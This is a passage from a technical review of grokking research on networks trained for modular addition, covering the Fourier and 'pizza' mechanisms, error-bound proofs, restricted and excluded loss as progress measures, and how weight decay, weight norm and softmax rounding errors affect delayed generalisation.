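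The choice of norm is the main limit on the result, because ordinary weight decay corresponds to a different one. If all the weights of a squared neuron double, its output grows eightfold, so eight neurons of half the size can produce the same output as one full-sized neuron. Their L₂,₃ norm is also the same, so spreading the computation over many neurons and frequencies doesn't increase the penalty. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is twice as large for the eight small neurons. The theorem doesn't show which networks are best under that penalty. Its conclusion that every frequency occurs also doesn't hold for the transformers, which use only a few.

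Experiments suggest the conclusion about single frequencies is more robust. When Morwani and colleagues trained neurons with squared activations and the L₂,₃ penalty, the margin approached the predicted maximum, and almost all the power in each neuron's input weights was at one frequency. With ReLU neurons and an ordinary squared penalty, the strongest frequency had about 90% of the power. This is close to the theorem's prediction, which doesn't account for the remaining 10%.

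### The ReLU layer as a numerical integral

Yip and colleagues worked with ReLU directly, in a transformer that has uniform attention and adds modulo 59. Its 512 neurons fall into four groups, one for each key frequency (12, 18, 21 and 22). The output phases are again twice the input phases. In the group for frequency 12, neighbouring phases are about 3 degrees apart on average.

With so many closely spaced phases, the sum over a group's neurons is nearly an integral over φ. Leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b, the integral has an exact value:

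∫ ReLU[cos((A + B)/2 + φ)] · cos(C + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(A + B − C),

where φ runs once round the circle. Yip and colleagues treat each neuron as a rectangle under the curve inside the integral. The neuron's phase determines where the rectangle stands, its activity and output wave determine the height, and the overall size of its weights determines the width. Adding up narrow rectangles is a standard way of calculating an integral numerically. The eight-neuron version of the pizza does the same with eight wide rectangles, which is why it is less accurate than the trained networks. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) also gives an explicit two-layer ReLU construction, for sums of several numbers, with input weights that resemble the pizza's.

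The integral makes it possible to bound the network's error without running the network. Yip and colleagues judge an explanation by how much computation it takes to prove something useful about the network. Checking every pair of inputs takes the most computation and requires no understanding of the neurons. They aimed for a proof that needs computation only in proportion to the number of weights.

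Their proof uses the fact that the curve is never steeper than 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase, the curve differs from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2d. Adding up these maximum differences over all rectangles bounds the total error. The calculation uses only the positions and widths of the rectangles, so one pass through the neurons covers every a, b and c. The team then adds an allowance for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phases.

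The table gives the errors as fractions of the integral's average size. Assuming that the neurons contribute nothing would give an error of 1 on this scale, so a limit on the error is informative only if it is below 1.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from checking all inputs | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved limit | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The network is thus very close to the integral, but the proof guarantees only a much looser match. Its error bounds are 10 to 16 times the actual errors because it assumes that all the deviations add up in the worst possible way. The deviations from crowded and sparse stretches of the circle partly cancel, but the team found no way to account for this with little computation.

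The limits are too loose to guarantee that the right answer always has the highest logit. They also cover only the |x|/2 half of the ReLU. The x/2 half is linear, so a table with one entry for each combination of an input and an answer can describe it. Proving that this network never makes a mistake would still require running it on every pair of inputs.

The same structure appeared in most of the 151 networks the team trained. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. These 100 networks had 358 frequency groups in total, and the numerical errors were below 0.1 in 82% of the groups. For those groups, the median proved limit was 47% of the error from assuming no contribution, about as good as the best results in the table.

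### How much counts as full understanding

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, uses a stricter standard. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that the center trained on simple tasks. The largest network that the center's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 parameters but did not succeed.

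For Hilton, explaining a network means estimating its loss or accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without testing it on examples. One way to judge such an estimate is to compare it with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. The other, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much remains unexplained. Every calculation in the explanation that happens to come out conveniently adds to the total, as does any part of the network's accuracy that the explanation didn't predict. Full understanding means the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

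The smallest worked example is a network with ten parameters that picks the smaller of two numbers. The researchers checked each region of inputs in which the network behaves linearly and worked out from the weights alone that it should fail about once in 13,000 tries, very close to its measured error rate. The number of such regions grows exponentially with depth, so for a deep network this kind of explanation would soon be longer than a list of all the weights.

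The 432-parameter network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers identified what several of its neurons compute, such as the largest number so far, but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy adequately. By this standard, finding meaningful parts inside a network is not enough to explain it.

Hilton mentions modular addition as earlier work that aimed at full understanding. Nanda and colleagues' transformer has more than 200,000 weights, so the number of parameters alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to explain. Modular addition is unusually regular, since one formula with a different phase for each neuron describes most of a layer. No one knew a comparable formula for the center's networks in advance.

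Progress on such networks has been slow. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described models with dozens to hundreds of parameters as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret", and proposed matching the accuracy of sampling as a more practical target. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites outside researchers to work on estimates of this kind, starting with untrained networks with random weights. The center's methods do better than sampling when these networks are wide, but break down as the networks get deeper.

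## Measurements during training: restricted and excluded loss

The dissections and proofs so far describe fully trained networks. Nanda and colleagues also had copies of their main network from earlier in its 40,000 epochs of training. Once they knew how the final network worked, they could check how much of its method was present in the earlier copies. They did this by turning two of their ablations into measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss with only the general method kept, and excluded loss is its loss with that method removed.

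### Computing the two losses

Both calculations start by running a saved copy on all 12,769 pairs. For each possible answer c, this gives a table of logits with 113 rows for a and 113 columns for b. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites the table as a weighted sum of 12,769 terms, each of which is a wave in a multiplied by a wave in b. (The constant counts as one of the 113 waves on each side.)

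To compute restricted loss, Nanda and colleagues keep the constant term and 20 others and set the rest to zero. The 20 are the products of waves that stood out in the finished network's logits, and they combine to form cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) at the key frequencies. Summing the kept terms gives new logits, whose cross-entropy is the restricted loss. Elsewhere the paper counts 40 terms, probably because it includes the waves in a alone and in b alone, which are too weak to matter in the finished network.

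Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs only, computed with the terms for the key frequencies deleted and everything else kept.

The two losses use different examples because excluded loss needs the training pairs, where memorised answers help. They don't help on unseen pairs. Restricted loss is nearly the same on both sets. Its logits are built from just cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)), which depend only on the sum, so a training pair and an unseen pair with the same answer get identical logits.

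Deleting a few frequencies should have little effect on memorised answers. Suppose an idealised lookup table gives the right answer a logit of 1 on every training pair (30% of all pairs) and has zeros everywhere else. Because the stored answers follow the sum, the table contains waves in a + b, with all 56 frequencies in equal amounts. Deleting five of them lowers the right answer's logit on a training pair by 0.3 × 5 × 2/113, from 1 to about 0.973. A pure clock's logits consist entirely of waves at the key frequencies, so the same deletion reduces them to zero.

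Excluded loss is computed on the training pairs, but in a real network it depends partly on the logits for unseen pairs too. In a footnote to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda explains that the coefficients to be deleted were fitted to the logits on all pairs. He thought that fitting to the training pairs alone would probably work as well.

Either loss could mislead on its own. If weight decay shrank the memorised part while the general method stayed the same, both excluded loss and ordinary training loss would rise. When excluded loss rises and training loss stays flat, the key frequencies must be making up for what the rest of the network has lost. Restricted loss shows whether those frequencies also give the right answers for unseen pairs.

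### Sparsity and the size of the weights

Nanda and colleagues tracked two more quantities. One is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Here it measures how unequally a matrix divides its strength among the Fourier components. The paper gives no formula, but the standard one, for n strengths sorted from the smallest, x₁, to the largest, xₙ, is

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ).

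The Gini coefficient is 0 if all components are equally strong. If m of the n components are equally strong and the rest are zero, it is 1 − m/n, so a matrix that used five of 56 frequencies equally would score 0.91. The team calculated it for the embedding and for the matrix from neurons to logits. In the finished networks trained on 40% to 90% of the pairs, it was between 0.62 and 0.80 for the embedding and between 0.77 and 0.91 for the other matrix.

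A network can generalise without reaching such high values. The three networks with a dropout rate of 0.5 all got more than 99.95% of unseen pairs right, but their embeddings had Gini coefficients of only 0.20 to 0.26. A high value therefore reflects how these networks solve the task when trained with weight decay, so a low one doesn't show that a network has failed to learn it.

The other quantity is the sum of the squared weights. Calculating it requires no knowledge of the network's task. It is useful here because weight decay acts directly on the size of the weights.

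### Three stages in the main run

Nanda and colleagues divide the run into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, followed by a stable period until epoch 40,000. (A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation, in this case the general method.) The curves move as follows:

| | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
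|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | ends somewhat lower |
| Test loss | high | high and flat | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Gini coefficients | almost flat | rise slowly | rise sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | rises | falls smoothly | falls sharply |

During memorisation, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is fitting its training pairs without the waves it will later depend on. Restricted loss shows that those waves are not yet useful.

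Training and test loss both stay flat for the next 8,000 epochs. Excluded loss rises over the same period because the network relies more and more on the key frequencies for pairs it had already memorised. Restricted loss begins to fall, which means that these frequencies increasingly favour the right answer for unseen pairs as well. The weights shrink throughout, and the team take this as a sign that weight decay drives the change.

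Test loss drops only after this. By then excluded loss has levelled off, so the network's dependence on the key frequencies is no longer growing. But the weights shrink faster than before, and the embedding loses most of its other frequencies. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the sudden improvement is the last stage of a gradual process, and that it happens because weight decay removes the memorised answers, which the network no longer needs.

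The four other networks with the same design went through the same sequence. All five had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times in each, so the end of memorisation does not predict when a network will generalise. Excluded loss also rose fairly smoothly before generalisation in a two-layer transformer, although the team show this for only one run. Excluded loss did not rise in a network trained without weight decay, which never generalised. This is a useful check, because a measure that rose in every long run would be of little use for tracking generalisation.

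### Why the test loss stays flat

A network can contain a partly working general method and still get nearly every unseen pair wrong, because each logit is the sum of what the general method contributes and what everything else contributes. The memorised part supports the right answer on training pairs, but on unseen pairs the same weights can still make a large contribution that does not systematically favour the right answer.

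A rough calculation shows how this hides progress. Suppose that the general method puts the right answer ahead of all others by L, and that the memorised part adds an independent random amount to each of the 113 logits, with a standard deviation of σ. There are 112 wrong answers, and the luckiest of them typically gains about 2.5σ. If L is zero, the network is right about 1% of the time. At L = σ accuracy is still only about 8%, while at 2.5σ it is about 48%, and at 5σ it is about 99%. A steady increase in the ratio L/σ therefore gives a long period of poor accuracy followed by a rapid rise. (Real memorised logits aren't independent random numbers, so the exact values don't carry over.)

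The ratio can grow because the general method gets stronger or because the memorised part gets weaker. Nanda and colleagues have direct evidence for the cleanup claim, which is that the second change matters for the jump. When they restricted the logits of copies saved during training to the five key frequencies, accuracy improved. Removing the other terms by hand therefore had the effect they attribute to cleanup, before the network had done it itself. This means the removed terms were interfering with answers that the network could already partly compute.

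Calling those terms "memorisation" is an inference, however. The deletion removes everything outside the key frequencies, including leftovers from the random starting weights, imperfections in the general method and waves at frequencies that the network later stops using. The team have no separate description of how the network stores its training pairs. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda likewise says it is unclear how memorisation works.

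### How far the stages overlap

The general method is still developing during cleanup, although the names of the stages suggest that it is already complete. Restricted loss keeps falling during this stage, and its curve bends at about the point where test loss begins to drop. It falls most steeply between roughly epochs 8,000 and 12,000, while test loss falls between about 9,000 and 13,000. The general method therefore begins to form long before the sudden drop in test loss, but it gains much of its strength at nearly the same time as the memorised part disappears.

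In the calculation above, L is growing quickly while σ is shrinking. Nanda and colleagues write that the circuit forms "well before" grokking, and it does start forming then. There is weaker evidence that the network had already finished learning the method and only had to remove what interfered with it.

The other boundaries are also gradual. Weight decay acts throughout training, and the sum of squared weights falls in both later stages, though at different speeds. After epoch 14,000, when cleanup has ended, the loss is still lower on the training pairs than on the others, so the network retains some of its memorisation.

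A network may memorise a given pair by degrees. Replying to a reader of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda guessed that a network fits a complicated curve to all its training pairs at once and that more parameters improve the fit slightly everywhere. Nanda had not tested this properly. If the guess is right, the fit would become coarser gradually during cleanup, and the network would not forget any particular pair at a single moment.

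So the three stages are best understood as periods in which different changes dominate. The boundaries at 1,400, 9,400 and 14,000 are convenient places to divide the curves, not points where one process stops and another begins.

### The need for the finished network

Calculating either loss requires the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read from the weights at the end of training. They could not have drawn the curves at epoch 5,000 of the main run, because they did not yet know which frequencies the network would settle on. They also could not have taken the frequencies from an earlier run, because networks trained from other seeds settled on different ones. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

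It also isn't obvious which checkpoint should count as finished. According to a footnote in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda's training run continued to epoch 50,000. Another small change occurred around epoch 43,000, when the "=" position began to attend significantly to itself. Training loss fell and test loss rose. Nanda could not explain this and used a checkpoint from before the change.

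Choosing the frequencies after training could make progress appear to start earlier than it did, because the frequencies the network ends up using are probably among those that happened to be strong at the beginning. Nanda mentions a plot by Eric Michaud in which the untrained embedding already looks rather circular when projected onto the directions that form a circle at the end of training. But hindsight can't explain the main result, which is that restricted loss stays high for the first 1,400 epochs and falls only later, even though it is calculated with the same frequencies throughout.

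Nanda and colleagues suggest a way round the problem in a footnote. For each saved copy of the network, one can delete each of the 56 frequencies in turn, compute the training loss after each deletion, and take the highest of the 56 losses. This maximum rises once the network depends heavily on any frequency. They report that the resulting plots, which they did not publish, look broadly similar to those for the ordinary excluded loss.

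This version could run during training because it needs neither the final weights nor a list of key frequencies. Its signal is probably weaker, since the other frequencies can partly compensate for a missing one. Still, deleting any single key frequency raised the loss considerably, at least in the finished main network.

The maximum does not require the finished network from the same run, but it still depends on knowing what kind of solution to expect. The 56 candidates were chosen because earlier dissections of finished networks had shown that these networks use waves in a + b. That knowledge is available from the start of another run on modular addition, but there is no such list of candidates for a task whose algorithm nobody has worked out.

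Computing the Gini coefficient doesn't require knowing the key frequencies, only that the Fourier components are the right ones to look at. But it rises sharply only during cleanup, when test loss is already dropping, so it gives little early warning. The sum of squared weights requires no knowledge of the task, but it also falls for reasons unrelated to the general method.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, use a measure that covers all the frequencies together. They average each neuron's activity over all pairs (a, b) with the same sum and subtract the neuron's overall mean, which leaves the part of the activity that depends only on a + b. They then calculate this part's share of the total variation in the neurons' activity. The share is 1 if every neuron responds only to the sum, and 0 if no neuron's average response varies with the sum.

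They trained 20 networks with one layer of ReLU neurons on addition modulo 31 and examined steps 4,500 to 12,000, a window chosen before the runs began. During those steps, every network got all its training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%, while the share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. This confirms with a different measure that features can change a lot while training loss barely changes. Their training method takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the result doesn't show how common this is with AdamW.

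The share ended at 0.12 in networks that had nearly solved the task, but even the network with the largest possible margin, which Morwani and colleagues described, has a share of 2/5 rather than 1. Its squared neurons also produce waves in a − b, 2a and 2b, which cancel in the logits but still count as variation in the neurons. A researcher watching the share rise would need to know the algorithm to tell how far the network still had to go.

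### Early change and prediction

None of these variants predicts when the jump will come, and Nanda and colleagues leave that problem to future work. Predicting it would require a threshold, such as a value of restricted loss at which test loss starts to drop, that also holds for networks not used to find it. The curves for the five seeds have similar shapes, but the team did not use them to test a prediction.

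Changing before the jump is also an easy test for a measure to pass. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) makes this point about a measure of agreement between a network's units. In all 179 of its runs that grokked, the network memorised the training set first, so anything that changes during memorisation also changes before grokking. By this standard, the most informative part of the excluded loss curve is the rise after epoch 1,400, because the network has already memorised its training pairs by then and the rise can't simply be a by-product of fitting them.

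Excluded loss also gives better evidence of a causal link than a correlation between curves would, because it comes from an intervention on the checkpoint being studied. If deleting the key frequencies raises the training loss at epoch 6,000, the network's predictions at that epoch depend on those frequencies. But the intervention changes only the logits, so it shows which parts of the output matter without showing how the attention heads and neurons produced them.

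How early the signal comes may also depend on the task. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) adapted both losses to a task about whether two numbers have the same parity, and found that restricted loss fell only about 50 epochs before test loss. For modular addition, too, the evidence comes from saved copies of runs whose outcome was already known. Barez and colleagues note that this is true of nearly all the evidence that internal changes can give early warning of new behaviour.

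### Applying the losses to a pizza network

The two losses assume that the general method's logits are sums of cos(w_k(a + b − c)), as in the clock. The pizza's logits also contain the factor |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|, which changes what the deletions do. The terms that restricted loss keeps contain only the average of this factor over all pairs, which is about 0.64. In the example modulo 7, at frequency 1, they affect the right answer's score as follows:

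| Pair | Pizza | Key terms only | Key terms deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 0.623 | 0.642 | −0.019 |
| (2, 6) | 0.223 | 0.642 | −0.419 |

Restricting the logits thus makes a pizza network's output resemble a clock network's. The pair (2, 6), whose points are almost opposite on this circle, gets the same score as every other pair. The restricted network performs better than the real one, even if the real one contains no memorised answers. In a pizza network, a gap between restricted loss and test loss could therefore come partly from the pizza method's weak spots, and restricted loss could fall earlier than the real method justifies.

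Excluded loss has the opposite problem, because the deletion doesn't remove the whole method. With a large modulus, it leaves about 19% of the variance that one circle contributes to the logits. This remainder still favours the right answer for about 56% of pairs, those whose points are fairly close together on the circle, and counts against it for the rest. Excluded loss should still rise as a pizza forms, since the deletion removes most of the support for the right answer, but it no longer measures how the network would perform without the general method.

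The accompanying pizzas that Zhong and colleagues found at doubled frequencies are a further difficulty. Their contribution to the logits can be rewritten as

−½ cos(w_k(2a − c)) − ½ cos(w_k(2b − c)).

Each of these waves depends on only one input, so restricted loss discards them. But they are part of the general method, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that they grow early in training. If so, restricted loss will not reflect that growth.

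Most of a pizza's variance is in the terms that restricted loss keeps, so both losses should still show that a general method is forming. A version of restricted loss designed for the pizza would fit the formula with its extra factor and keep that part of the logits. This also matters for the main run of Nanda and colleagues, where the neurons receive sums instead of products at three of the five key frequencies. If the network passed through a more pizza-like state while those circles were forming, some of restricted loss's early lead over test loss would be an artifact of the measure.

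## Interventions that speed up, delay or undo generalisation

While a network groks, its weights shrink and its embedding loses most of its waves, but either change could accompany generalisation without helping to cause it. To find causes, researchers have to change the training and see whether generalisation comes earlier, later or not at all.

### Amounts of data and kinds of regularisation

Nanda and colleagues trained their one-layer transformer on different shares of the 12,769 pairs modulo 113:

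| Share of pairs used for training | Result |
|---|---|
| 10% or 20% | No generalisation within 40,000 epochs |
| 30% to 50% | Grokking, later with less data |
| 60% or more | Generalisation at once, with no delay |

As in the experiments of Power and colleagues, the amount of data hardly affected how fast the networks fitted their training pairs.

These percentages don't carry over to other moduli. With p = 401, networks trained on 20% or 30% of the pairs generalised immediately, while those trained on 5% or 10% never did. The absolute number of training pairs doesn't determine the outcome either, since 10% of the pairs modulo 401 is about 16,000, which is more than the total number of pairs modulo 113. With p = 53, networks failed to generalise at the usual weight decay of 1 but grokked at 5. The team suspects that so few pairs can be memorised with small weights, and that only stronger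 weight decay favours the general method.

Without regularisation, the transformer modulo 113 never grokked. The paper states that less weight decay makes grokking slower, but the average times it gives show the opposite: about 3,000 epochs for a weight decay of 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 for 1, and 20,000 for 3. The figure caption also says that less weight decay is slower, so the 3,000 and 20,000 are almost certainly swapped. Other experiments support this correction. Liu and colleagues used the same network and found that the time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay over about two orders of magnitude. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained similar transformers modulo 97, and those with a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.3 had not generalised after 25,000 steps.

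Nanda's team also replaced weight decay with other kinds of regularisation. The networks with a dropout rate of 0.2 or 0.5 all grokked, but none did with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of the weights to the loss. The team guesses that dropout and weight decay both lead a network to spread its computation over many neurons, as the clock requires, while an L1 penalty favours using few. But they only tried penalties of 1, 10 and 100, which may have been too strong. Lin and Wang found grokking with an L1 penalty on another task, so the penalty doesn't always prevent it.

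### Why weight decay might favour the general method

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed a reason why weight decay has this effect. They measured the size of a network's weights by the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They called a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small norm.

Once a network gets every training pair right, it can still lower its cross-entropy loss by making its logits larger, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay penalises large weights. A more efficient circuit can produce the same logits with smaller weights, so training should gradually strengthen it at the expense of a less efficient one. If the general method is more efficient than memorisation but takes longer to learn, the result is grokking.

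The team demonstrated this with a simulation in which two fixed lookup tables compete. One table has the right answer for every pair, while the other has the right answers for the training pairs and assigns high confidence to wrong answers elsewhere. Gradient descent adjusts only the strength of each table. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, the test loss fell after a delay. When the general table was less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables were equally fast to learn, it fell immediately. The simulation shows that competition between an efficient, slowly learned solution and a less efficient, quickly learned one is enough to produce grokking, but it doesn't show that real networks contain these two solutions.

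The theory also explains why the amount of training data matters. A network that memorises must store something new for each extra training pair, so it needs a larger norm to keep its logits equally large. One that uses the general method already gets the new pair right, so it needs no change. With only a handful of pairs, memorising should be more efficient, meaning that it needs a smaller norm to produce the same logits. At some critical dataset size the two methods are equally efficient, and above it the general method is more efficient.

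To check this, Varma and colleagues trained one set of networks on random answers, which leave nothing to generalise. To study the general method, they trained others on large datasets and kept those in which the expected waves made up more than 95% of the size of the logits. For logits of a given size, the norm grew with the amount of data in the memorising networks and stayed the same in the general ones. The values varied a lot between random seeds, perhaps because some sets of key frequencies are more efficient than others. Memorising random answers is also only a proxy for memorising real sums, whose regularities a network might partly exploit.

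### Undoing generalisation

If a critical dataset size exists, grokking should be reversible. Varma's team trained a network on all pairs modulo 113 until it answered them all correctly, then continued training it on a subset. The subset was consistent with what the network had learned, but if it was small enough, memorising it should have been more efficient than generalising, and the network should have gone back to memorising.

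As the theory predicted, networks that had generalised stopped doing so when trained further on a small enough subset of the pairs, an effect called ungrokking. Accuracy on the omitted pairs stayed high for larger subsets but dropped sharply, almost to zero, below a certain size. The strength of weight decay had almost no effect on where the drop occurred. The theory predicts this too, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both memorising and generalising without changing which has the smaller penalty. These results are the best evidence for the theory. Neural networks often forget old tasks when they learn new ones, but that doesn't explain why the threshold would be sharp or independent of weight decay.

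It also suggests another explanation for the failures modulo 53. If weight decay affects only how soon a network generalises, the networks with a weight decay of 1 may just have needed more time. The same could be true of the 20% runs modulo 113, since they had about 2,550 training pairs and Varma's team put the critical size somewhat below 1,500.

Near the critical size, the two methods might also coexist. The team trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with accuracy that had risen late and only partway, which the team called semi-grokking. One of these settled at 83%. Many other networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, and the team guesses that many of the semi-grokked networks would eventually have done the same.

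Semi-grokking is weaker support for the theory than ungrokking because the theory allows it without requiring it. The simulation shows why. Let g and m be the strengths of the general and the memorising table, and let P_G and P_M be the norms they need at strength 1. Multiplying all the weights of a network with κ layers by s multiplies its output by s^κ, so the weight decay penalty is proportional to

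P_G² g^(2/κ) + P_M² m^(2/κ).

On the training pairs only the total g + m matters, so the best split has the smallest penalty. With κ = 1, this gives g/m = P_M²/P_G², so memorising still gets a fifth of the total strength if it needs twice the norm. With κ above 2, any split has a larger penalty than putting all the strength on the table with the smaller norm, so no mixture is stable. It isn't clear which case applies to a transformer, where both methods may share the same weights.

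### Holding the weight norm fixed

Liu and colleagues explained the delay by the norm of the whole network instead of the efficiency of its parts. They trained networks while holding the norm at different values and compared the results. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is shaped like an L, high for small norms and close to zero for all larger ones. The test loss is shaped like a U and is low only in a middle range. A network whose norm is too large can therefore fit the training examples quickly without generalising, and must then wait for weight decay to bring the norm down. If weight decay γ shrinks the norm exponentially from w₀ to the right value w_c, the wait is proportional to

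ln(w₀/w_c)/γ,

which agrees with the inverse relation they measured.

Liu's team started a transformer for addition modulo 113 at 0.8 times its usual weight norm and rescaled the weights after every step so that the norm stayed constant rather than rising and falling as it normally does. Training and test accuracy then rose together, and the delay in generalisation almost disappeared.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) interprets its measurements to mean that a network generalises when its norm crosses a threshold. In five networks of the same width, the typical size of a weight at the moment of grokking was 0.0219, with a standard deviation of only 0.0032, although the networks took very different times to get there. But all five networks were free to change their norm, so the similar values could also be a by-product of training under similar conditions.

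Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested the threshold directly. They first let networks with one layer of neurons learn addition modulo 59 freely, and found that they generalised when the norm was about 54.6. They then trained identical copies but, from a point after memorisation, held the norm at that value or at a lower or higher one:

| Norm held at | 46.4 | 54.6 | 62.8 | 71.0 |
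|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median steps, learning rate 0.001 | 1,492 | 4,077 | 13,426 | 27,925 |
| Median steps, learning rate 0.008 | 587 | 1,256 | 8,007 | 16,893 |

The networks generalised at every norm, so there is no threshold in this range, but higher norms slowed them down. If ρ is the held norm divided by 54.6, the time to generalise grows roughly as e^(7.4ρ), though this growth is slower at the highest norm. At the lower learning rate, raising the norm by about half made the networks 19 times slower to generalise, whereas raising the learning rate eightfold made them only about two to three times faster.

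The effect depends on keeping the norm fixed. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights only once, training soon reversed the change in norm, and the time to generalise hardly changed. The effect was also much weaker in a transformer with layer normalisation, which rescales the network's activations, so the size of most weights matters less.

An earlier version of the experiment stopped after 20,000 steps, and the highest norm seemed to prevent generalisation. With 30,000 steps, most networks with that norm generalised. Other reports that networks "never" grok, including those above, may also come from training runs that were too short.

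These experiments keep a condition fixed for most of training, so they don't show when that condition matters. To test this, Lin and Wang took copies of networks saved at many points on the plateau, briefly raised or lowered weight decay, then restored it and continued training. They ran about 239,000 such branches from 70 original runs, 16 of which were on modular addition. Changes made early in the plateau shifted the time of generalisation, but in no consistent order of strength. With later changes, the higher the weight decay, the earlier the network generalised.

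This ordering appeared while test accuracy was still at chance. In the most closely studied task, parity, the norm stayed within about 4% of its value at memorisation throughout the plateau, so some change in the networks' state other than a slow drift in the norm must explain why they began to respond differently. But the analysis includes only runs with a clear plateau, so it may not describe networks that generalise more gradually.

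### Generalising without weight decay

Networks can generalise without weight decay, as the division run of Power and colleagues did. Varma's team accepted that such cases make their account incomplete and suggested that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, asked the opposite question, which is why so many networks fail to generalise without regularisation. They traced many of these failures to rounding errors. Suppose the right answer's logit is ahead of all the others combined by m. Its probability is then

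1/(1 + e^(−m)).

The usual 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits. When m exceeds about 16.6, e^(−m) is so small that adding it to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed probability is then 1 and the loss is 0, so the part of the gradient that would raise the right answer's logit becomes zero. Prieto's team calls this softmax collapse, after the function that turns logits into probabilities.

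After memorising the training data, a network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its logits by the same factor, which makes it more confident without changing its predictions. In many networks, enlarging all the weights together has this effect. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation the updates pointed largely in this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers. The logits therefore keep growing until rounding stops the learning.

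The team tested this on networks with two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough training data, accuracy on unseen pairs began to rise, then stopped rising when the collapse began. The collapse began later with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. When the networks trained on only 40% of the pairs, it came before accuracy on unseen pairs had improved at all, even with 64-bit numbers.

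They then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly, which they called StableMax. With this change, the network trained on 40% of the pairs grokked without regularisation while its weight norm rose substantially, so grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm. Conversely, setting the right answers' part of the gradient to zero by hand stopped generalisation much as the rounding errors had.

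StableMax also changes the loss that the network minimises, so its success might not come only from avoiding rounding errors. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) isolated the effect of rounding errors by rearranging the calculation so that the computer never adds a tiny number to 1, which leaves the loss mathematically unchanged. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay, test accuracy reached 61% with the standard calculation and then dropped to 23%, but continued to 85% with the rearranged calculation.

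The sudden drop comes from the optimiser. Adam and AdamW divide each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. This average shrinks towards zero during the collapse, so when some gradients return, dividing by it produces a huge step. Barron and colleagues found that rounding can harm training even with weight decay. On addition modulo 31, the corrected calculation made all five networks grok faster and raised average test accuracy from 94% to 100%.

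Rounding errors explain why learning stops, but not why generalisation is delayed in the first place. For the delay, Prieto's team blames the growth of the logits itself. They removed it by changing the gradient g before each update to

g − ((θ·g)/(θ·θ)) θ,

where θ is the list of all weights. This deletes the part of the gradient that would only make the weights larger or smaller together. Networks trained in this way generalised without first overfitting. A transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

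Small updates at right angles to the weights barely change their norm, so this method resembles the fixed-norm training of Liu's team. Both methods nearly eliminated the delay in generalisation. On this view, weight decay helps mainly by cancelling the growth of the weights. This is compatible with the circuit-efficiency explanation, because weight decay could also favour the more efficient circuit. But efficiency under weight decay can't be the general cause of grokking if networks also grok without weight decay.

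The loss function matters for the same reason. With squared error, the logits have fixed targets, so the loss eventually rises if they keep growing. Prieto's team uses this to explain why networks with one hidden layer can grok without regularisation when trained on squared error. In networks of this kind, Mehendale and Chopra found that raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 increased the time to generalise only from 12,700 to 13,400 steps.

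### Forcing the rank down

Another possible cause of grokking is a fall in the rank of the weight matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can produce an output. Trained matrices usually produce at least a little output in every available direction, so researchers often calculate an effective rank, which counts strong directions more than weak ones. If k directions are equally strong and the rest are unused, the effective rank is k. Effective rank tends to fall when a network groks, and some researchers have proposed that a pressure towards simpler, low-rank solutions causes grokking.

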